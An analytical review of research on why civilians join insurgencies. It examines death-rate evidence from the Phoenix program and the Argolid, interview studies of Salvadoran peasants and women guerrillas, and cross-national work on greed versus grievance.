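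The two papers' tables allow a rough version of the correct comparison, which uses only files that officials opened while the suspect was at large. Of the 25,638 people with such files, about 1,700 later died, were captured or defected. These include 492 of the 8,079 confirmed suspects (6.1 per cent), which leaves at most about 1,200 of the 17,600 unconfirmed suspects (6.9 per cent). The figures are approximate because the papers' periods differ by six months and Douglass suspects that some of the updates are coding errors. Even so, the gap of about nine to one almost disappears, and the estimates of 38 and 4.7 innocents per agent no longer have any basis. Douglass concludes that confirmation may have affected who got caught, but that the database cannot show it. He thanks Kalyvas and Kocher for comments but does not record whether they accepted the correction.

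None of this shows that Phoenix found the right people. More than half of those it neutralized had been unknown to the security forces beforehand, and a militia patrol could have shot anyone and then reported the victim as Vietcong. Kalyvas and Kocher also cite testimony from outside the database. An American adviser remembered an informant who cleared three generations of family debt by reporting the creditors as Vietcong. Douglass, who views the program more favorably, thinks it tracked many suspects with verifiable links to the Vietcong and posed a credible risk to people who were thinking of joining. If he is right, repression in those years worked more as Tullock's equation assumes, by making it more dangerous to join.

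Even a reliable count of innocent victims would not have shown that joining was safer. Suppose a district has 9,500 ordinary people and 500 agents, and soldiers kill 100 people there, of whom 90 are innocent. An ordinary person's risk of being killed was just under 1 per cent, and an agent's was 2 per cent. Joining would have been safer only if more than 95 of the 100 dead were innocent, because ordinary people outnumber agents by 19 to 1. In this district, a ratio of 38 innocents killed per agent would make joining safer, but a ratio of 4.7 would not. Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledge that they did not know what share of South Vietnam's population belonged to the Vietcong. They also did not know how the suspects had been chosen.

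The database also leaves out the civilians whom the Vietcong killed and most deaths from battles, bombing and shelling, which killed far more people than the raids on suspects did. It is even less useful for judging the risks to full-time guerrillas, who were in more danger from battle, because Phoenix targeted clandestine agents.

### The Argolid, 1943–44

The Greek evidence avoids several of these problems because it covers both fighters and civilians, and killings by both sides. The civil war in the Argolid lasted about a year, during the German occupation. Communist-led guerrillas called ELAS fought local militias that collaborated with the Germans, and both sides recruited among neighbours. Using archives and more than 150 interviews, Kalyvas and Kocher found that the Germans and the militias killed 353 people in the region's villages between September 1943 and September 1944, and the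 rebels killed 372.

About nine in ten of the victims were men of military age, between 18 and 45. Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that there were 13,542 such men, so the comparison looks like this:

| Group | Men | Killed | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian men of military age | 13,542 | 653 | 4.82% |
| Local rebels | 500 | 20 | 4.00% |
| Local militiamen | 300 | 14 | 4.67% |
| All local fighters | 800 | 34 | 4.25% |

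The figure of 653 corrects an apparent misprint. Kalyvas and Kocher report that the occupation side killed 318 men of military age and the rebels killed 353, which would total 671. But their percentage for the rebels' victims, 2.47, matches 335 men, which brings the total to 653. Both 318 and 335 are nine-tenths of the total killed by each side, after rounding, so they look like estimates from those totals rather than separate counts of men by age.

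Kalyvas and Kocher also compare the 4.82 per cent with a much smaller figure, 0.25 per cent, and call this contrast starker. The 0.25 per cent is the 34 dead fighters as a share of all 13,542 men of military age, most of whom never fought. Even if half of the fighters had died, it would be only about 3 per cent, so it doesn't measure how dangerous fighting was. The fair comparison is between 4.82 and 4.25 per cent.

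That difference is small. At the civilian death rate, about 39 of the fighters would have died instead of 34. The count of dead rebels comes from a book that Emmanouil Vazeos published himself in 1961, and it could plausibly have missed a few deaths. Chance alone could also explain the difference, since 34 deaths among 800 men are compatible with an underlying rate of about 3 to 6 per cent.

The number of men in each group is uncertain too. The figure of 500 rebels is the strength of an ELAS regiment that recruited mainly from the Argolid and neighbouring Korinthia, but the 20 dead are only those from the Argolid. If some of the 500 came from Korinthia, the death rate among the Argolid's rebels was higher. If fewer than about 415 were local, it would exceed the civilian rate. Kalyvas and Kocher assume that men of military age made up 30 per cent of the population. That would mean three in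 five males were between 18 and 45, which seems high for a farming region with many children. A lower share would raise the civilian death rate. Their resulting figure of 13,542 men also includes the fighters.

Fifteen more local rebels died in December 1944, when the communists tried to seize power in Athens. Kalyvas and Kocher exclude them because violence against civilians had subsided by then. That makes sense for a comparison of the occupation year, but a man who joined in the summer also risked having to fight in Athens later. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

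| Change | Civilian men | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.82% | 4.25% |
| Take the 800 fighters out of the civilian total | 5.12% | 4.25% |
| Men of military age are a fifth of the population | 7.23% | 4.25% |
| Only half of the 500 rebels came from the Argolid | 4.82% | 6.18% |
| Add the 15 deaths in Athens | 4.82% | 6.13% |

The last row exaggerates the risk, because the regiment had grown to 3,500 men by October 1944 and some of the 15 may have joined late. The growth also complicates the other rows. A civilian was in danger for the whole year, but a rebel who joined in July faced the risks of fighting for only two or three months, so the yearly risk of fighting may have been higher than 4 per cent.

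The death rates, however, understate the danger to civilians more than the danger to rebels. They leave out the hundreds of civilians whom the Germans sent to prisons and camps in Greece and to slave labour in Germany. They cover more of the risk to rebels, because the Germans did not take rebels prisoner and shot many after capturing them. Kalyvas and Kocher also judge that civilians who helped the rebels were in no greater danger than other civilians. Most of the people whom the occupation side killed died while trying to run from their villages.

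The figures are good evidence that staying at home in the Argolid was unsafe, but they are too weak to support Kalyvas and Kocher's stronger conclusion that it was "clearly" safer to be a fighter.

The rebels accounted for about half of the civilian death rate, 2.47 of the 4.82 percentage points. The Germans and the militias killed 2.35 per cent of men of military age, well below the 4 per cent death rate among the rebels. If the rebels had not killed civilians, joining them would have been more dangerous than staying at home. So a man who joined ELAS to be safe was partly escaping from ELAS, which brings his motive closer to coercion. The danger was probably not the same for everyone, because the rebels chose most of their victims individually, often after neighbours had denounced them.

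### Later counts

Most later researchers who counted the dead village by village were trying to explain where armed groups kill civilians and how they choose their victims, rather than whether joining was safer than staying out. Their work, which Kalyvas (2012) reviewed in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, does show how much the danger of staying at home varied from place to place. One study of Vietnam used the American military's ratings of who controlled each hamlet. The Vietcong aimed most of their selective violence, meaning violence against particular people for what they had supposedly done, at hamlets that they mostly but not completely controlled. The heaviest bombing and shelling fell on hamlets under total Vietcong control. The risk to a farmer who stayed out of the war therefore depended on who controlled his hamlet, and a single national death rate would not describe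 it.

In earlier work that Kalyvas summarises, Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government carried out a disproportionate share of its selective violence in contested and partly rebel-held areas, where villagers should have been afraid to inform. Communities that gave the government more information suffered less indiscriminate violence. People there could reduce the danger from shells by helping the government, so the danger of staying out did not have to push them towards the rebels.

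A direct measurement would need the dates when each fighter joined and died. Gergin, Duru and Cetin (2015), in *Profile and Life Span of the PKK Guerillas*, a study of the Kurdish rebels fighting the Turkish state, note that such data on insurgents are scarce. Kurdish fighters may have run a much higher risk than fighters in the Argolid. The political scientist Güneş Murat Tezcür, who grew up in another part of Turkey, wondered whether he would have joined if he had been born in the southeast. His university, UCF, quotes him as saying he would then "fight and basically get killed before reaching the age of 25". His remark is not a measured death rate, but if most recruits expected something similar, few can have joined to be safe. Tezcür (2016), in *Ordinary People, Extraordinary Risks*, combined biographical data on 8,266 Kurdish militants with interviews of their relatives, and concluded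 that the decision to rebel is as much political as economic and social.

### From danger to motive

Even if the death rates in the Argolid were exactly right and fighters were a little safer, we would not know that anyone joined for that reason. Kalyvas and Kocher make the same point about Phoenix, where they could not determine how the violence affected recruitment. People act on the danger they believe they are in, and they may have been badly informed. A young man in the Argolid in the winter of 1943 had perhaps heard about a burned village and a cousin who had come home alive from the mountains, but he could not have known the death rates for the year ahead.

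An average is also a poor guide to the risk any particular fighter would have run at home. The men who joined may have been those with the most to fear if they stayed, such as known communists whom a militia was likely to come looking for. Such men could be right to think the mountains safer, even if that was not true for most of their neighbours. But young men who liked danger may also have joined when they could have sat out the year in relative safety.

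Death records also cannot separate fear from outrage. Cederman et al. (2020) argue that both motives draw recruits when a state attacks members of an ethnic group. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people about their motives. When they did so in Sierra Leone, some former fighters said they had felt safer inside an armed group.

In Greece, too, people had reasons other than safety to join. William McNeill, an American envoy there who later became a well-known historian, thought that an ELAS soldier "lived a good deal better than did the ordinary peasant". The soldier ate better, escaped the drudgery of farm work and could believe himself a hero in the tradition of the bandits who had fought for independence from the Ottomans. McNeill found it easy to see why that life attracted so many peasants' sons, and he did not include safety in his explanation.

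## Field interviews with El Salvador's insurgent peasants

Interviews can record people's motives for taking part in a war, which death records don't show. Between 1987 and 1996, starting while the war was still going on, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood asked peasants in El Salvador why they had helped the guerrillas. She concluded that their main reasons were moral and emotional. The sociologist Jocelyn Viterna later interviewed women who had lived in the guerrillas' camps, and more than a third said they had gone there because they saw no other way to stay alive. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wood studied people who helped from home, while Viterna mainly wanted to explain why others left home for the camps.

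### Estates, terror and peace

Before the war, almost everyone in Tierra Blanca, a town near the Pacific coast, worked on a single estate, the Hacienda California. They walked to the cotton fields each morning past soldiers' quarters and the gun ports of a bunker. Coffee, cotton and sugar estates had taken over much of the land peasant communities once farmed, and many campesinos, as the rural poor call themselves, had little land or none. The state backed the owners. National Guardsmen lived on the large estates to put down unrest. After an uprising in 1932, government forces killed tens of thousands of people, most of them indigenous.

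Protest grew in the 1970s, partly through networks of religious activists. The president announced a limited land reform in 1976, but landlords and hard-line officers defeated it. When workers on the Hacienda California struck for higher wages in 1979, the National Guard responded with violence. Most of the entries for 1980 in Wood's chronology of the war are killings. Assassins murdered Archbishop Óscar Romero in March, and six days later government forces fired on his funeral march and killed 35 people. In May the Salvadoran and Honduran armies killed at least 300 refugees at a river on the border. That November the country's small guerrilla groups founded the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front, or FMLN, which fought the government until the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

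The war killed more than 75,000 people, about one Salvadoran in 56. A UN-sponsored Truth Commission attributed more than 85 per cent of the serious acts of violence it analysed to state agents or people under their direction. The killing of campesinos was worst and most arbitrary from about 1979 to 1983. It then fell considerably, partly because the United States had made its aid to the government depend on human rights.

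### Wood's fieldwork

Wood worked in the town of Tenancingo and in Usulután, the department that includes Tierra Blanca. Neither side fully controlled these areas during the war. Much earlier writing on peasant rebellion relied on police reports, government documents and the writings of revolutionary leaders, and Wood thought peasants' own accounts might add something these sources lacked. In her chapter of *Passionate Politics*, a 2001 collection of essays on emotion in social movements, she reports interviewing more than two hundred peasants who had taken part in the insurgency, many repeatedly over four or five years. She also interviewed peasants who had not supported it and military commanders on both sides. Anderson (2004), reviewing her book for the magazine *America*, notes that she spoke to wealthy Salvadorans as well.

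Some interviews were private and others took place in groups. In *Explaining Insurgent Collective Action*, a chapter of her 2003 book, Wood describes driving to a farmhouse on the side of a volcano, where she expected to meet three or four leaders of cooperatives. More than twenty people turned up, and the interview lasted four hours because almost everyone wanted to tell what had happened to a brother or sister, or about a time they had occupied some property. Such a meeting produces many accounts quickly, but people speaking in front of their neighbours may leave out whatever doesn't fit the group's shared story.

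Wood also asked a dozen teams of campesinos to draw maps of their area before and after the war. Each pair of maps took two full days, and she did not pay the teams. On the first map of one estate, La Normandía, cooperative members drew cotton fields, an airstrip and the National Guard's barracks. On the second, the barracks were gone, and about 175 cooperative members were growing maize, sesame and chillies on their own plots. She could use the maps to establish who had farmed which land without relying on what anyone said about their motives.

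Wood estimated that about a third of the people who stayed in these areas supported the insurgents, a figure she calls "necessarily rough". Everyone who stayed had to give the guerrillas some tortillas and water from time to time and refrain from informing on them. Government troops took food and water too. Wood regarded this minimum as coerced, so she counted as supporters only people who did more, such as those who gathered intelligence, carried supplies or joined organisations allied with the FMLN. The other two-thirds are as important to the argument, because they lived in the same places under the same landlords and armies.

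### Her case against reward and protection

Wood argues that material rewards do not explain why peasants supported the insurgents. Before the war, organising brought violence and hardly any gains, and in the first years of fighting the guerrillas had little to give civilians. From about 1984, people could farm land that the owners had abandoned, and they had more freedom from landlords and security forces. Wood found that people could farm this land whether or not they supported the insurgents, so it was easy to benefit without helping them, and most people did.

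Wood acknowledges that her argument does not cover the end of the war. Once it was clear that a settlement would give land to the people occupying it, participation rose rapidly and occupations spread. She sets this period aside because each person who joined now stood to benefit. Reward therefore did draw people in once it depended on taking part.

It is harder to say when people began to expect such a reward. Residents of Tierra Blanca started planting on the Hacienda California in 1983, at first in secret and later as rent-paying tenants. In 1987 a few dozen of them formed a cooperative to strengthen their tenancy. The cooperative elected militant leaders in 1990, and in May 1991 its members took over the estate, blocking the entrance when a commercial farmer who had leased it from the owners arrived with the National Guard. They eventually won title to part of it. Someone who joined in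 1987 may already have hoped for more secure access to the land than his neighbours had. The people who drew Wood's maps also told her that secure access to land was an important motive. She shows convincingly that people could plant a field without helping the rebels, but it is less clear that helping them gave no advantage in keeping it. However, an occupier in the late 1980s could not have known how the war would end, and leaders of occupations were especially likely to be killed.

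Wood also doubts that class or community pressure can explain who helped. Supporters came from several kinds of poor rural household, but so did the many campesinos who informed for the government or joined its patrols. The old peasant communities had broken up long before the 1970s, as estates expanded and people travelled further to find work. Wood found little evidence that neighbours could hold one another to such a dangerous commitment.

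Wood's case against protection as a motive is more specific to these places. When the army advanced in the early years, some campesinos fled with guerrilla units, and some of those later became supporters. Many others went home when the fighting moved on, or took refuge in the cities and gave the rebels no further help. For most of the war, the FMLN could offer little protection in the areas she studied. Even in its northern strongholds it could not stop air raids, and many civilians there left for refugee camps. Kalyvas and Kocher themselves expect people to flee in such conditions.

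### Taking part, defiance and pleasure in agency

If neither land nor safety explains why a third helped and two-thirds did not, something else must. In 2001 Wood named two benefits of acting, the expression of moral outrage and the pleasure of agency. Her later work, including her formal model, lists three because it treats the value of taking part and defiance as separate benefits. Milan's blog post *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96* quotes a 2009 passage in which Wood explains how the three fit together.

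The moral worth of taking part mattered before the war, when many people joined protests for economic reform because they had come to believe that God wanted social justice. A member of one land-occupying community told an interviewer that "God the Father made the land for everyone". He thought a rich man also had a right to land, but only to a parcel the same size as everyone else's.

Campesinos defied the authorities at first because they had been humiliated, and later because of the killings. A former tenant labourer on an estate remembered being unable to disagree with anything the authorities said. "The human person was just one more farming implement," he told Wood. Another man said his activism came from resentment, and that he had sometimes cried when he couldn't finish his assigned work. After soldiers and death squads began killing people, helping the guerrillas became a way to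 refuse to submit. Some campesinos felt they would be less than human if they didn't express their rage.

Pleasure in agency required some success. Landlords had justified their position by claiming that campesinos could not run a farm, and a cooperative leader responded, "We are capable of managing these properties". When Wood asked one man how life had changed, he put his hands together and bowed without meeting her eyes, then stood up straight and beat the air with his fist. Wood acknowledges that this could have been bravado, but notes that several cooperatives had kept their land when the owners tried to take it back. Most of the mapmakers chose to sign their maps, nearly always with their titles as cooperative leaders, even though they knew she planned to publish the maps and some groups had discussed beforehand whether signing was dangerous.

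Wood expects this pleasure to matter little to people such as middle-class environmentalists, who probably take their ability to act for granted, but to be strong where people have long had to defer to others, as they had on these estates. So one man could consider the war a partial success while doubting that wages would ever rise. He said it had been fought over land, "but that we not be seen as slaves, that we've won".

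The weight of the three reasons changed as state terror rose and fell. In the protests of the 1970s, the moral worth of taking part mattered most. At the height of the killing, open protest became almost impossible, and the few who helped the guerrillas did so secretly and individually. Wood thinks defiance motivated most of them, perhaps along with a wish for revenge. Later, as repression eased and the FMLN drove landlords out of much of the countryside, people founded cooperatives and occupied estates together. Because they already had land to farm, she believes they took part increasingly for the pleasure in agency. This sequence fits her formal model, in which that pleasure grows as more people take part.

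Support may also have grown for a simpler reason. Danger fell over the same years, and people who had been angry all along may have waited until supporting the insurgents was less likely to get them killed. Wood's model allows for this, but the rising numbers cannot show how much of the growth came from pride and how much from lower risk, and her evidence for pride is what people told her.

### Were helpers in more danger than their neighbours?

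Some of Wood's own interviews support Kalyvas and Kocher's objection that she has not shown that helpers faced greater risk than other poor farmers. A young woman from the hamlet of La Peña, where many people fled in 1982, said of those who stayed, "We were all seen as guerrillas." Her brother disappeared that year. Early helpers also acted in secret, which would have made it hard for soldiers to tell them from anyone else.

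Other evidence suggests that known participants were in more danger. The Truth Commission found that the authorities automatically treated any organisation that questioned official policy as working for the guerrillas, and its members as subversives. One cooperative leader spoke of "half a battalion of dead" among those who had promoted cooperatives. As the violence became less arbitrary, the difference in risk between activists and their neighbours probably grew. However, this evidence does not include the death rates for both participants and non-participants that are needed to answer Kalyvas and Kocher.

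Wood found that support for the insurgents was scattered between 1980 and 1983, when the army was killing most indiscriminately, and spread after the killing declined. If people had helped mainly because staying out was too dangerous, support should have been widest in those early years. Most of those who were afraid then seem to have left. So the security motive explains little of the help that campesinos gave from home later in the war. It could explain more about those who moved into the guerrillas' camps, whom Wood's chapter leaves out.

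### Women who became guerrillas

When the FMLN disbanded in 1992, about 30 per cent of its roughly 13,000 members were women. Viterna (2006), in *Pulled, Pushed, and Persuaded*, studied how rural women had come to join. In 2001 and 2002 she lived for a month or two in each of six villages, in districts that had seen some of the heaviest fighting. Her assistants surveyed households to find out who had lived in a guerrilla camp. In each village she chose seven former guerrillas at random, along with seven other women of similar ages. Only one woman refused an interview. The final group of 82 contained 38 guerrillas, 12 collaborators who had regularly helped the camps while living at home, and 32 women who had done neither in any formal way.

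The guerrillas gave three kinds of account, and the circumstances in which they joined differed accordingly.

| Viterna's name for the group | Women | When most of them joined | Usual circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicized | 7 | 1980–81 | Already active in a political or religious organisation |
| Reluctant | 14 | 1980–83 | Fleeing army violence with nowhere else to go |
| Recruited | 17 | 1985–91 | Young, and approached by FMLN recruiters in refugee camps or resettled villages |

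The reluctant guerrillas come closest to the security motive. Most of them fled attacks on whole villages. One, whom Viterna calls Lulu, said she hadn't wanted to go to the mountains but that "the love of life is strong". Six of the 14 had belonged to political or religious organisations before, but none mentioned this when explaining why she went. At least six were looking for relatives who were already in the camps, so family often explains where these women went after fear made them leave home.

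Yenifer was about 11 when soldiers attacked her village, captured her and her mother, and made them cook and wash clothes for 30 days. After the soldiers released them, guerrillas took her mother and sister to a refugee camp, but Yenifer stayed with the guerrillas because she had heard that Honduran soldiers raped girls who tried to enter the camps. Viterna looked for confirmation of such rapes and found none. Yenifer's case shows that a choice made for safety can depend heavily on rumour. She was also convinced that the guerrillas would kill her if she lived in an area the army controlled.

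Blanca's case is one of coercion. She reached the Honduran border with her family, but the guerrillas escorting them singled her out and sent her back to the war zone. Other women told Viterna that the FMLN did this to protect young women, yet guerrillas who became pregnant apparently entered the refugee camps without difficulty. Reluctant guerrillas with young children also eventually moved to the camps, while childless women had to stay. The FMLN thus partly decided how long women remained guerrillas, whatever had led them to join.

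Safety does not explain why the largest group, the recruited guerrillas, joined. Sixteen of the 17 were living in refugee camps or in villages that refugees had resettled under FMLN protection, and they left relative safety to fight. The youngest was eight and the oldest 18. They spoke of adventure or revenge. Magaly just wanted to see what life with the guerrillas was like, while Elsy "wanted to fight like my father had fought" and to avenge what had happened to her family. The wish for revenge counts as conviction, though recruiters worked hard to encourage it. Guerrillas or their supporters ran schools in the camps and held political meetings for groups of girls. Recruiters also chose whom to approach. Among 26 women who lived in refugee camps and never joined, they had approached half of those missing a parent or partner, but only a quarter of those with complete families. An army massacre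 in 1981 could therefore lead a woman to volunteer in 1987, long after she had escaped the danger.

Joining the guerrillas did not keep people safe for long. Viterna cites an estimate that nearly 6,000 civilians died in 1982, three times the number of guerrillas killed. That implies about 2,000 guerrilla deaths, or about 15 per cent of the force if it already numbered 13,000 that year. Even if all 6,000 civilian deaths had been among one-tenth of the country's five million people, the civilian rate would have been 1.2 per cent. Other counts of civilian deaths are higher, but it would take more than twelve times as many deaths to match the guerrillas' rate. One FMLN commander told Viterna that his zone had 114 fighters and support staff when he arrived, and that only 17 survived the war. A woman whose village the army was about to attack was in more danger at home than these averages suggest,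 so the camp may still have been the safest place she could reach that week, though almost certainly not over several years.

The 12 collaborators are the closest match to Wood's campesinos, and what they said mostly supports her account. Nine said they had helped because the cause was just. Susana, who had five young children and would not leave them to join a camp, thought it was "a sin not to do what you can do". But the other three had helped in order to survive, and their accounts do not fit the claim that helpers gained no more than anyone else. Marina's family had been living on bananas. Once they began cooking for the guerrillas, the guerrillas fed them and brought them maize, rice and beans. Celestina's parents told recruiters that they would go on collaborating only if their daughters stayed at home. Food and exemption from recruitment are selective incentives, and Wood's interviews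 in other parts of the country could not rule out such incentives in these villages.

Viterna compared women guerrillas with women who were not guerrillas and found that 82 per cent of both groups had close relatives active in the FMLN, so the guerrillas' family ties are not good evidence that families recruit. Earlier membership of a political or religious organisation did distinguish the two groups, at 40 per cent of guerrillas against 16 per cent of the others, though most of the guerrillas had no such background. A similar comparison would help test Wood's explanation. If the two-thirds who stayed out were just as outraged as the third who helped, outrage cannot explain why only some helped. Wood interviewed non-supporters for her book, but her chapter on emotional benefits leaves them out, so its quotations show how supporters felt but not whether their neighbours felt differently.

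### Accounts given afterwards

Both researchers had to rely on memory, and the people they interviewed had reasons to remember events in particular ways. Every dated quotation in Wood's 2001 chapter comes from 1992, although the chapter is about choices made up to twelve years earlier. By then the interviewees were mostly leaders and members of cooperatives that were still negotiating their claims to land. A cooperative that could describe its occupation as a long struggle for justice had a better claim than one that had moved in when it became safe. The interviewees may also have wanted a visitor from an American university to think well of their cause.

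Wood was aware of these problems and checked for them where she could. She told people at the start that she did not represent any source of funds, and she saw no loss of enthusiasm over years of visits that brought them no material benefit. Few journalists or researchers had been to the communities she studied in Usulután, unlike some guerrilla strongholds in the north, where organisations gave their testimony as if from a script. Many of her interviews in Tenancingo took place between 1987 and 1991, during the war. These facts make it less likely that people were reciting a story for money or for the press. They do less to rule out the tendency to explain old decisions by beliefs formed later.

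She also used a 1991 survey of contested areas. Of the campesinos who were occupying land, 69 per cent said that one should trust the army "almost never", compared with 19 per cent of farmers who owned theirs. This difference shows that the rebellious outlook she heard about existed outside her interviews. But the two groups differed in property as well as participation, and the occupiers could have lost their trust in the army while defending the land against soldiers for years. A comparison with landless peasants who had not joined the insurgency would have been more informative.

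One piece of prewar evidence fits poorly with the anger that Wood's interviewees remembered. The Jesuit sociologist Segundo Montes, using a 1973 survey of campesinos, described the rural poor as resigned to their poverty and full of reverence for civil and military authority. Wood cites him to show how little solidarity there was to build on. Her interviewees may already have felt this resentment and hidden it from strangers, which would have been prudent in a country where the National Guard lived on the estates. Or it may have grown during the war, and people later remembered it as older than it was.

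Viterna could plan for the problem from the start. She asked first about events, such as where a woman had lived and with whom, because people remember events better than attitudes. She dated them by massacres, the paving of a road or the ages of children, and only then asked how the woman had come to be in a camp. She also tested whether women's present opinions affected their accounts, for example whether those disappointed with the FMLN, by then a political party, were more likely to say that it had forced them to join. She found no significant link. The one link she found was that politicized guerrillas were more likely to be community leaders when interviewed. With only 38 guerrillas, however, she could easily have missed weaker links. Her later book, *Women in War* (2013), draws on 230 interviews with both men and women.

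Neither study could include the dead. Viterna suspects that politicized women served longer and did more dangerous work, so fewer survived to be interviewed. If so, the share of guerrillas who joined out of conviction was higher than seven in 38. Wood's interviews with campesinos may also underrepresent conviction, since activists were frequent targets, but they leave out the dead who might have said that the war had not been worth it.

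The hardest question for Wood is whether people expected to take pleasure in their own agency before they first took part, or discovered it only afterwards. She says in an endnote that she cannot tell from her interviews. If they discovered it afterwards, it explains why they continued, but something else must have brought them in.

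## Comparisons of countries and rebel groups: resources against ideology

Wood and Viterna interviewed people from a few districts of one country, so their work cannot show how much conviction matters in other wars. Economists tried to answer that question by comparing countries. The best-known study found that wars broke out mainly where a rebellion was easy to finance and staff, and that inequality and repression predicted them poorly. The World Bank publicised an early version as evidence that greed fuels civil wars, although the data cannot show this. Political scientists then compared rebel groups to see whether those with money attract different people from those that can offer only a cause.

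### Greed against grievance

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, start from the principle that rebellion, like murder, needs both motive and opportunity. Political scientists had mostly explained civil war by motive, arguing that people rebel where their grievances are unusually severe. In the economists' account, many people are willing to rebel, but they rarely have the chance to build and pay for an army.

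"Greed and Grievance in Civil War", by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, covers 161 countries and 79 civil wars from 1960 to 1999. Collier and Hoeffler estimated the chance that a war would begin in each five-year period. Their measures of opportunity included exports of primary commodities (raw materials such as oil, minerals and crops), from which rebels can extort money. They also used average income, male secondary schooling and economic growth to indicate how much a young man gives up by joining a rebellion. For grievance they used ethnic and religious division, political rights, and inequality of income and land.

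| Average | No war began | War began |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $4,219 | $1,645 |
| Male secondary school enrolment | 44% | 30% |
| Growth over the previous five years | 1.7% | −0.2% |
| Primary commodity exports as a share of national income | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Democracy score (0 to 10) | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Income inequality (0 to 1) | 0.406 | 0.410 |
| Land inequality (0 to 1) | 0.641 | 0.631 |

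Inequality hardly differs between the two columns. The democracy scores differ a lot, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Collier and Hoeffler controlled for the economic measures. Of their grievance measures, only ethnic dominance stayed in the final model. A country where the largest ethnic group made up 45 to 90 per cent of the population had nearly twice the risk of war. When they combined the two sets of measures, dropping the grievance measures did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.165), but dropping the opportunity measures did.

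Commodity exports had the most striking effect. If x is their share of national income, they add 18.9x − 29.4x² to the log odds of war. This rises until x reaches about a third and then falls. With the other variables at their averages, the estimated risk was about 22 per cent at the peak and 1 per cent for a country with no such exports. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that a government with as much oil as Saudi Arabia's can afford to make rebellion hopeless. Many peaceful countries had either very few commodity exports or a great many, so the average share in the table is slightly lower where wars began.

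The Economist, the New York Times and the Financial Times all covered Collier and Hoeffler's finding that primary commodity exports are associated with civil war. Fearon's *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* then showed that small changes to the sample and the recovery of missing figures undermined the result, even in Collier and Hoeffler's own data. Fearon thinks any real association comes from oil, which makes the state a tempting prize and tends to go with weak government, rather than from oil money helping rebels get started. The findings on income have held up better. Blattman and Miguel count low income and slow growth among the most reliable predictors of civil war, though they warn that war also makes countries poor.

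### Why national figures do not reveal motives

Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that they cannot observe motives. Wars will begin where looting is profitable if greed is common, or where resentful people can finance an army if resentment is common, whether or not it is justified. Because both accounts predict the same statistics, Collier and Hoeffler conclude that their evidence does not show that rebels are criminals. An earlier draft (Collier and Hoeffler 2002) was blunter, reporting that greed "considerably outperforms grievance", but the published version refers to opportunity instead of greed. Collier and co-authors (2009) overturned some of the earlier results and went further, arguing that rebellion happens where it is feasible, whatever the rebels' motives.

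Low income is just as ambiguous, because poor men give up little by enlisting, may be angry about being poor, and often live under governments too weak to stop them. To show that forgone income matters, Collier and Hoeffler point to the Russian Civil War, in which the Reds and Whites had four million desertions and the desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter. The recruits were peasants with harvests to bring in. This is good evidence that they lost something by staying in the army, but both armies conscripted, so we can learn little from it about why anyone would have volunteered.

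National averages are also a poor guide to the people who fight. In a country of ten million, a rebel army of 5,000 is one person in 2,000, and its members may be richer, poorer or angrier than their neighbours without noticeably changing any national figure. Blattman and Miguel criticise the literature for testing theories about individuals with data on countries, and for treating a lack of evidence for a cause as evidence that it has no effect.

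### Inequality between groups

The weak result for inequality depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose half the people in a country earn one unit and the other half earn three. The Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, is 0.25 whether each ethnic group has equal numbers of rich and poor people or one group has all the rich and the other all the poor. Most people would expect more conflict in the second case.

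In 2011 the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch replied to the economists by measuring inequality between ethnic groups, which the Gini coefficient misses. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output around the world to calculate each group's output per person. Their measure was [ln(g/G)]², where g is the group's output per person and G is the average for the country's groups. It is zero for a group at the average and grows as the group gets further above or below it. It would be about 0.48 for the poor group and 0.16 for the rich one in the divided country above, and zero for both groups in the mixed country.

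"Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War" (2011), by Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch, found that in very unequal countries, groups much richer or much poorer than average fought civil wars more often than groups near the middle. Cederman's earlier work with Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min had linked rebellion to a group's exclusion from government, especially when the group had recently lost power. Grievance therefore does predict war when researchers measure it by comparing the groups that might rebel.

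The result for rich groups fits poorly with the idea that people rebel because they have little to lose, since members of rich groups give up more by fighting. But it doesn't show that they fight out of conviction. People in a rich region may want to secede because they resent subsidising the rest of the country or because they want to keep the money, and Collier and Hoeffler had mentioned secession to avoid redistribution. Members of a poor, excluded group may be angry, but the army may also be more likely to attack their villages, which would give them a security motive. The estimates also measure output where a group lives, so a foreign-owned mine can make poor people look rich. Data on ethnic groups describe the people who rebel more closely than data on countries do, but very few members of a group of two million fight.

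### Looting as an end and as a means

Contrasting greed with grievance also makes looting look like a motive, when it may be a way of paying for a war. Kalyvas (2001), in *"New" and "Old" Civil Wars*, asked whether people fight to loot or loot to fund the fighting. If looting funds the fighting, seizing diamonds may differ little from the "revolutionary taxes" that observers accept from groups with a recognised ideology. He also asked who does the looting, since a commander may steal while his men believe in the cause, or the other way round.

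Kalyvas disputes the view, popular in the 1990s, that rebels had once fought for ideals and now fought for loot. Armies famous for their ideals had looted too. The historian Vladimir Brovkin concluded from Soviet records that the Bolshevik rulers of Kharkov and Kiev in 1919 were "thieves and rapists". In Vietnam, American advisers often let members of one CIA-sponsored force keep the money they captured. Krijn Peters and Paul Richards interviewed young fighters in Sierra Leone, where outsiders often explained the war by diamonds alone, and found that many had thought carefully about its politics. Kalyvas argues that outsiders missed such political thinking because they listened mainly to city-dwellers and government supporters, and did not recognise beliefs that rebels expressed through religion and local custom.

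He does not claim that all these fighters were really motivated by ideals. A psychologist who had treated hundreds of fighters in Liberia said that they joined to get food, to stop others killing their families, for adventure, or because someone would otherwise have killed them. These reasons include security, reward and coercion, but no political cause.

### Weinstein's recruitment problem

*Inside Rebellion* (Weinstein, 2006) studies rebel groups rather than countries. Its explanation of why some groups terrorise civilians and others show restraint begins with who joins them.

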